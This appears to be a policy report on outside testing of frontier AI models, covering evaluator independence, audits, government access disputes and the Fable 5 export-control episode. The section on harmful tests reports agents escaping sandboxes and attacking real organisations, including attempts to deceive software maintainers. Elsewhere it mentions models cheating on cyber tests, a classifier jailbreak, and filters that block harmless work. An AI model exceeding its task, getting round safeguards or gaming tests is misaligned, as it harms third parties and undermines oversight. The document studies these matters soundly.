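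Taxpayers fund the government institutes. METR has relied on donations and accepted free access to models from developers, but not fees. Specialist firms usually work for the developer under contract. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats independence as a spectrum, with a developer's own staff as the first party, contractors as the second, and only independent researchers as the third. Developers tend to call all outside testers "third-party evaluators", which makes a paid contractor sound more independent than it is.

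The developer also has considerable control over what the public learns. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, reports that evaluators may publish their own results after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them, or the company may summarise the findings itself. Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on biological weapons could contain instructions for making them. But readers can't tell whether a company removed something dangerous or something embarrassing. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), frontier companies largely control the whole process, from choosing and paying the testers to interpreting the results.

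Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Some of those doubts are political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about AI. So an evaluator could be financially independent of every developer and still lack the trust of the politicians who would have to act on its findings.

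### How access changes the result

If a model refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator with an ordinary customer's account can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. To find out, the evaluator needs the developer to switch off the filter.

The evaluator also needs time to make many attempts. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of twenty. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95^10), and might wrongly report that the model can't do it. After a hundred attempts, the chance of missing it is below 1%. OpenAI advises evaluators to use the strongest tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably assemble, and doing so also reduces this error.

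Too little information can cause the opposite mistake. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. An evaluator who sees only the final score could mistake a model that cheated for one that has the skill. Reading a step-by-step record of the model's actions helps to tell the two apart.

Some risks arise inside the company and don't appear in any test of a released model. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get much the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. METR conducted the first one in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Such access also creates risks, because thieves can target an evaluator who holds a company's secrets. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, consulted 39 experts to identify which risks come with different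 kinds of access and how to reduce them. Developers have good reason to worry about these risks, but can also use them as an excuse to refuse access.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Testing a model can show that it helps with a cyberattack, but someone has to examine the company to find out whether a thief could copy the model from the company's computers, or whether managers overruled employees who wanted to delay the model's release.

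*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of frontier AI companies. Auditors would use confidential information to check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

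Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
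| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and decisions, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that only twelve employees can copy its most powerful model. An auditor at the lowest level might read the policy and ask the head of security about it. At the second level, the auditor might interview other staff and inspect the access logs. To reach the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had falsified the logs or kept a second copy of the model elsewhere.

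Even the lowest level is above what most outsiders can do today, since most assessments rely on public information and products. An audit can go out of date within days because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching conditions to each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

They also worry that a developer that pays for its own audit could shop around for a lenient auditor. Their remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. A new body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. European banks already face a milder form of oversight, because the authorities can reject the attackers a bank proposes to hire.

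Nearly fifty people contributed to the paper, and several work for organisations that already evaluate AI models and could gain business if audits became standard. This is a reason to scrutinise the proposal, though few people outside those organisations know enough to write it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the focus on auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, as there are for measuring a company's profits, and developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* adds that producing evidence and judging it are different jobs, which may need different skills. Someone who is good at breaking into computers, for example, may have no special insight into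 whether the company as a whole is safe.

Cotra is right about the most speculative risks, and a certificate that an AI would never turn against people would be worth little at present. But many of a developer's claims are more mundane. An auditor can check whether a promised filter is switched on, or whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. The failures of July 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about whether a test environment is cut off.

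### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether developers act on what outsiders tell them. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler covered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, about two and a half each.

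The paper then narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings. It classed a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met preset criteria for significant risk.

For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and be proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

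| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 100% |
| With a qualifying company response | 25 | 14.0% |
| Without one | 154 | 86.0% |

The paper also found evidence that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), though only one case involved binding action.

The requirement for attribution matters a great deal because the same repair can be counted in two ways. Suppose an institute reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice on poisons, and the developer retrains the model so that the next version refuses. The finding counts among the 25 if the developer states in the release notes that it made the change because of the institute's report, and among the 154 if it mentions only "improved safety".

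The study doesn't count private or unattributed repairs, so the 86% is not the share of problems that companies left unrepaired. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, the share without any response would be 43%. For that share to fall below 10%, they would need to have dealt with about nine in ten. Companies very likely made some repairs quietly, since publishing the details of a security fix can help attackers. But it would be surprising if companies that advertise their safety work had kept almost all of their repairs quiet.

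The count could also make the companies look better than they should, because a documented safeguard may not work. GAO's false applicants, for example, got past checks that CMS had officially repaired. The study is also biased against the companies, because it covers only published reports and so misses any problem that an evaluator reported privately before release and the developer then fixed. Such problems may be the easiest to fix, because no customer depends on the model yet.

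The paper finds limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. It compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up. Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the recommendation isn't surprising, but the figures support it even on a charitable reading. British bank supervisors know which repairs each bank has finished because they ask for confirmation, but nobody keeps such a record for AI models.

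### The September 2026 dispute over British access

AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with the major developers. It says the British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. In September 2026, a request from the US government interrupted this arrangement.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

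Explaining the request, a senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the White House had followed this policy with every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the models went to partners abroad. The security argument is serious if a model can find weaknesses in software that American hospitals and power companies use, but it is less convincing when the developer is about to sell the model to the public.

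Neither company replied to Kelly before publication. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reported that neither company had objected and that Anthropic had limited AISI's access to another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It was probably easier for both companies to comply with the White House than to argue publicly with their own government.

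On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again share models with AISI before release without getting into trouble in Washington, though they were not required to.

Opus 5.5 did undergo some outside testing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of the model, conducted in partnership with Anthropic and dated the day of its release. But METR and AISI have different strengths, and a second evaluator may notice what the first missed. AISI can test a model once it is on sale, but by then the results are too late to affect the decision to release it. A bank supervisor in London does not have this problem, because it can order a bank to submit to a test.

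### When the tests themselves caused harm

To measure how much a model could help a skilled criminal, evaluators often switch off its filters and ask it to break into an invented company's network. In 2026, several models working as agents went beyond the invented targets and acted against real ones.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The intrusions began in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not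 noticed them.

All three incidents involved test environments that Irregular supplied. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one incident, the invented company also had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human oversight. Claude mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, though one older model carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised this.

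AISI's incident came to light on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of damage.

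Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave, because the runs were not independent (some agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left online) and because a mistake in the instructions for several runs made the task look impossible to solve legitimately.

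Unlike Irregular, AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately. A human attacker would have it, so a test without it might underestimate the danger. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of giving access to earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough. It also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In an ordinary penetration test, the rules of engagement set these limits and the target's owners agree to the attack, but the people AISI's agent tried to deceive had not consented.

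AISI stopped all related evaluations, disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models, and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of the alert. It then announced new rules:

| | During the incident | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open, on the assumption that agents would use it to download tools | Staff must justify it for each evaluation, and finer controls limit where agents can go |
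| Monitoring | General security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the fact | Monitoring of each evaluation as it runs, able to block an action |
| Design of the test | Relied partly on the model to stay within the task | Assumes that the model may exceed its task, limits the possible damage in advance, and checks that the task is solvable |

AISI resumed at least some of this work within two months, before it had finished its security changes. On 28 September it published a new evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. This time the attacks took place in simulations. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made so far and the work that remained.

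Anthropic announced on 31 August that external cyber testing of its models had resumed, with new safeguards. Reuters reported that the company had paused outside tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and its internal tests only briefly. A long pause would also have been risky, because models keep improving and evaluators need to find out what they can do.

According to the legal news service Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power. This is hard to believe of AISI, which had to admit its own mistakes. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

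Both Anthropic and AISI turned to METR for an independent review. According to Anthropic, its agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. This access is generous, but METR also evaluates Anthropic's new models in partnership with the company. There are so few qualified evaluators that the same organisation examines the models, the developer and a government institute that tests the developer's models. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it may miss it in all three.

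### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial tests, but it does not require outsiders to do the testing. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. They can forgo the external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

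The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means in practice. A developer could therefore give an evaluator a week of customer-level access and argue that it had complied with the code. Developers that refuse to sign, as Meta did, have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

No US federal law requires frontier developers to allow outside testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose to what extent third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

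Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that were before members of Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to stop the release of dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, and developers could no longer choose whether to let them in. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

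## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Outside testing is voluntary in the United States, but in June 2026 a finding by outsiders led the government to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

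Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block apparent requests for help with hacking. A serious weakness in those classifiers could therefore give any customer the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

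### From launch to return

Official statements confirm the main dates, but most accounts of the hours before the order come from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Company statement |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls senior officials about the bypass | Press account, unnamed sources |
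| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Press account, unnamed company source |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users that night | Company statement; the press later published the letter |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again | Letter seen by reporters; company statement |
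| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls | Public statements by both sides |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Company statement |

The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

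The department had never used this power over emerging technologies, according to an export-control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The legal basis for this use is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself, and that the department had traditionally treated similar cloud services as outside its export rules. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. One company sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

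The partial restoration of 26 June covered only Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use it, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### How the finding reached the government

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share its report, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' later article *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for security advice and that it doesn't share the details.

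Kahn (2026) noted in *Fortune* that it is unclear why Amazon tested the model or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon may therefore have skipped coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security.

Very few people outside the government are known to have read the report when Lutnick signed the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening, that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and had shared it with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Moussouris wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The press accounts do not identify which officials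 read it before the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But if Amazon first called on Thursday evening and officials demanded a shutdown by early Friday afternoon, the government had less than a day to test the finding before acting. An unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) does not make clear whether they came before or after the order.

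The public has seen neither Amazon's report nor the government's tests. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick to ask for the technical evaluations, the names of the people who prepared them and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to avoid the order. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said publicly that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic could have refused to withdraw the model within 90 minutes and still been willing to work on the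 flaw. In a statement that evening, Anthropic called the finding narrow and the order a misunderstanding, which gave officials some reason to think the company was not taking their concern seriously.

### The dispute over severity

In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models. Sacks added that the bypass got through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. However, The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the claim of a Chinese connection rests on anonymous sources.

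Anthropic replied that other models could do everything in Amazon's report. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report could check it. Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting a scale for judging such findings.

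The comparison is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what else the bypass could do. According to Moussouris, the researchers used known vulnerabilities and others they had planted themselves. If a test contains only easy flaws, strong and weak models will both find them. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusual, but to learn whether it could, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

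Anthropic's account also became less reassuring over time. In its first statement, the company mentioned a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it also acknowledged the exploit demonstration, but still called the behaviour routine defensive work. Yet the company's own list of what Fable 5 should block includes writing exploits. Part of the disagreement may be over words, because a programmer may need a test that triggers a flaw to prove that the flaw is gone, and the same test can show an attacker how to exploit it.

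Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work, the kind programmers need every day to find, repair and retest flaws, and argued that nobody could remove it without making the model worse at defence. Her first claim persuasively describes what the researchers did, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process on someone else's software. Anthropic's later fix gave her second claim some support.

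Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, so she was not a randomly selected expert. But she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and no other outside reader has publicly contradicted her. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted an expert the administration saw as a "radical Democrat", but this doesn't affect whether Moussouris described the report correctly.

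By 15 June about a hundred security professionals, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe and Google, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Fable 5's safeguards were already strict enough for specialists to joke about them. They also said it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders while Chinese models were improving. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that a comparable OpenAI system was not subject to the controls.

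Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. They still knew what other models could do, because they used those models at work. But their claim that Mythos is not unique conflicts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5, and an earlier Mythos model had been the first to complete both simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Anthropic argued more narrowly that Mythos 5 is exceptional but the bypass did not reach what makes it exceptional, which is easier to defend.

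The signatories' point about defenders is strongest for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted organisations that already had a model with fewer safeguards, so suspending their access did not fix a flaw in Fable 5's filters.

The government's best argument is that a later bypass might expose much more than the first, which found only simple flaws. An official told Axios that no other company's model reached the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But this risk existed before the launch, and a source close to the company said Anthropic had announced the launch to the government several times without meeting an objection. Testers had by then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and a narrow one added little to what officials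 already knew.

On the public evidence, the finding justified an urgent investigation but not a worldwide suspension. The government may have evidence that would change this judgement, but it has not released any. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised questions about the administration's motives. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models.

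### The new classifier and its false alarms

To stop the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected Anthropic's earlier changes as inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts are compatible, because safeguards can be strong in general and still have a particular gap.

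The 99% figure applies to one technique, and an attacker may vary it or keep trying. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and it monitors for repeated attempts.

The repair took 18 days, whereas the US health insurance marketplace still accepted false applicants a decade after auditors first reported the problem. Anthropic also publicly attributed the change to an outside finding, which developers rarely do. The speed fits Van Loo's view that tests lead to repairs when failure has consequences. But because of the secrecy, outsiders could not judge whether the repair's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

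Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a "safety margin". It has not published the false-alarm rates, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. The old filter stops 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones. The new filter stops 99% of the attackers' requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

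| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' requests blocked | 90 | 99 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Harmless share of all blocked requests | 99.1% | 99.5% |

The new filter blocks nine more of the attackers' requests and 9,999 more harmless ones, or 1,111 harmless requests for each extra attack blocked. As with stricter checks on insurance applicants, this ratio depends on how common misuse is. If one request in a hundred came from an attacker, the same change would block only 11 more harmless requests for each extra attack blocked.

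Whether 1,111 is too many depends on what the nine requests would have achieved. If one of them would have helped someone shut down a hospital, most people would accept the inconvenience, especially as a blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. But if the nine attackers can get the same help from another company's model, the new filter achieves almost nothing. Moussouris argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that they can, and that the false alarms do most harm to organisations too small to qualify for Mythos. Her argument is convincing for the simple flaws in Amazon's report, since weaker models can find them, but it doesn't apply to flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

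Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5 should block also includes penetration testing and red-teaming, because a request for help with an authorised attack can look exactly like a request from a criminal. Anthropic addresses this by vetting users. In October, its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access with fewer blocks for vetted security professionals. At that time, Anthropic's general models still blocked most security work, and the company was still trying to reduce false alarms. Vetting does not help ordinary programmers who trigger the filter while repairing a website.

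### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The companies and the government had argued about severity without any agreed way to measure it. Anthropic therefore proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

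| Criterion | Question | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | One technique works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a real attack? | It works on the first or second try |
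| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It is already public |

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example when nobody can fix the flaw soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

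Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have rated as severe. The same behaviour today would rate as level 0, because ordinary scanners can detect the flaw.

By this standard, Amazon's finding would probably have rated as level 0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That rating would have settled the June dispute in Anthropic's favour, which is a reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring. Measuring only the gain over existing tools is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but it can hide a growing danger. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and someone finds the same kind of jailbreak in both. Each company could rate its own jailbreak as harmless because the other's model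 offers the same help, even though attackers had no such help a year earlier. A government would also need to track what all available models allow an attacker to do.

In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. The company carried out a related part of the plan sooner by opening a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 directly.

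### The conditions for lifting the controls

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to a letter seen by Reuters, he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warning of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

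These terms set no deadlines or measurable targets, so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has kept them. It is also unclear how the department has applied them since July. The controls do not appear to have returned. In October, Anthropic listed a successor, Fable 5.1, among its generally available models.

An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June had already invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if they did not take part.

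## How security testing and AI evaluation compare

The jailbreak severity scale that followed the Fable 5 dispute borrows from software security, which has spent about three decades developing routines for rating, reporting and repairing flaws. Many specialists want AI evaluators to adopt more of these routines. Some carry over easily, but others assume that a flaw behaves the same way every time and can be removed, which is often untrue of AI models.

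### How security handles a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that she can download other people's applications to the city permit office by changing a number in the web address. Under coordinated disclosure, she first reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software. She keeps the details secret for an agreed period while the company writes a patch. This period is usually 90 days, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The flaw then becomes public, so every office using the software knows to install the patch. The deadline also gives the company a reason to hurry. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can bring them together.

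A published flaw normally gets a number, such as CVE-2026-26980, in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Approved organisations issue the numbers, and the non-profit MITRE handles disputes. With the number, the permit office and the software company can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In most cases, version 3.1 adds a score for the possible damage to a score for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place. For a flaw that gives a stranger complete control of a computer over the internet, without a password or any action by a user, the sum is

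5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which becomes 9.8.

If the attacker can reach the flaw only from the computer itself, the second number falls to 2.52 and the score to 8.4.

A flaw's CVSS score is a poor predictor of whether anyone will exploit it, which matters more as the list of flaws grows. By mid-November 2026 one public count had reached 97,664 CVE entries for the year, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, but attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. A team that repairs everything in order of score could spend months on flaws that no attacker will exploit. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, therefore recommends also considering evidence of exploitation, how exposed the system is and what a break-in would cost the business. The CVE records also need work, and in September the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework for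 improving their quality, as Hale (2026) reported in *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*.

Governments have made parts of this system compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a policy for receiving reports of flaws, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up coordinated disclosure, according to *FLARE-AI*.

### What AI developers accept as a flaw

AI evaluation has a counterpart to most of these routines, but usually a less settled one:

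| | Software security | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flaw | A fault that lets someone break a security rule, such as reading another user's files | Potentially any behaviour that breaks a safety or security policy, though developers disagree about jailbreaks |
| Threat model | Often based on what known attackers do | Often left unstated |
| Rules of engagement | Agreed in writing before a test, as in CBEST and TIBER-EU | Often unclear to uninvited testers, and the terms of service may forbid the test |
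| Legal protection | Promises from some companies, and a US policy against prosecuting good-faith research | Similar promises, but less clear for research on harmful answers |
| Severity | CVSS | No common scale, though Anthropic and its partners have drafted one for jailbreaks |
| Disclosure | Private report, then publication, usually under a shared number | Usually a separate report to each developer |
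| Repair | Often a small change to the code | Retraining or filters, which may only make the attack less reliable |
| Retest | Often a single run | Many runs |

*FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other unwanted effects. Many companies accept reports of a much narrower range of flaws. Of the 264 companies building AI products that Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies.

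All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them, and only one of the seven that mentioned models making things up accepted reports of that. These counts leave out companies that took no position, so they don't show what share of the industry would accept jailbreak reports.

Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. That is a reasonable basis for turning away a jailbreak that makes a chatbot write a rude poem, but a poor one when the jailbreak helps the user attack someone else, because the victim is outside the session.

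Companies also differ in how much they pay for AI flaws compared with ordinary ones. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

### Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of security

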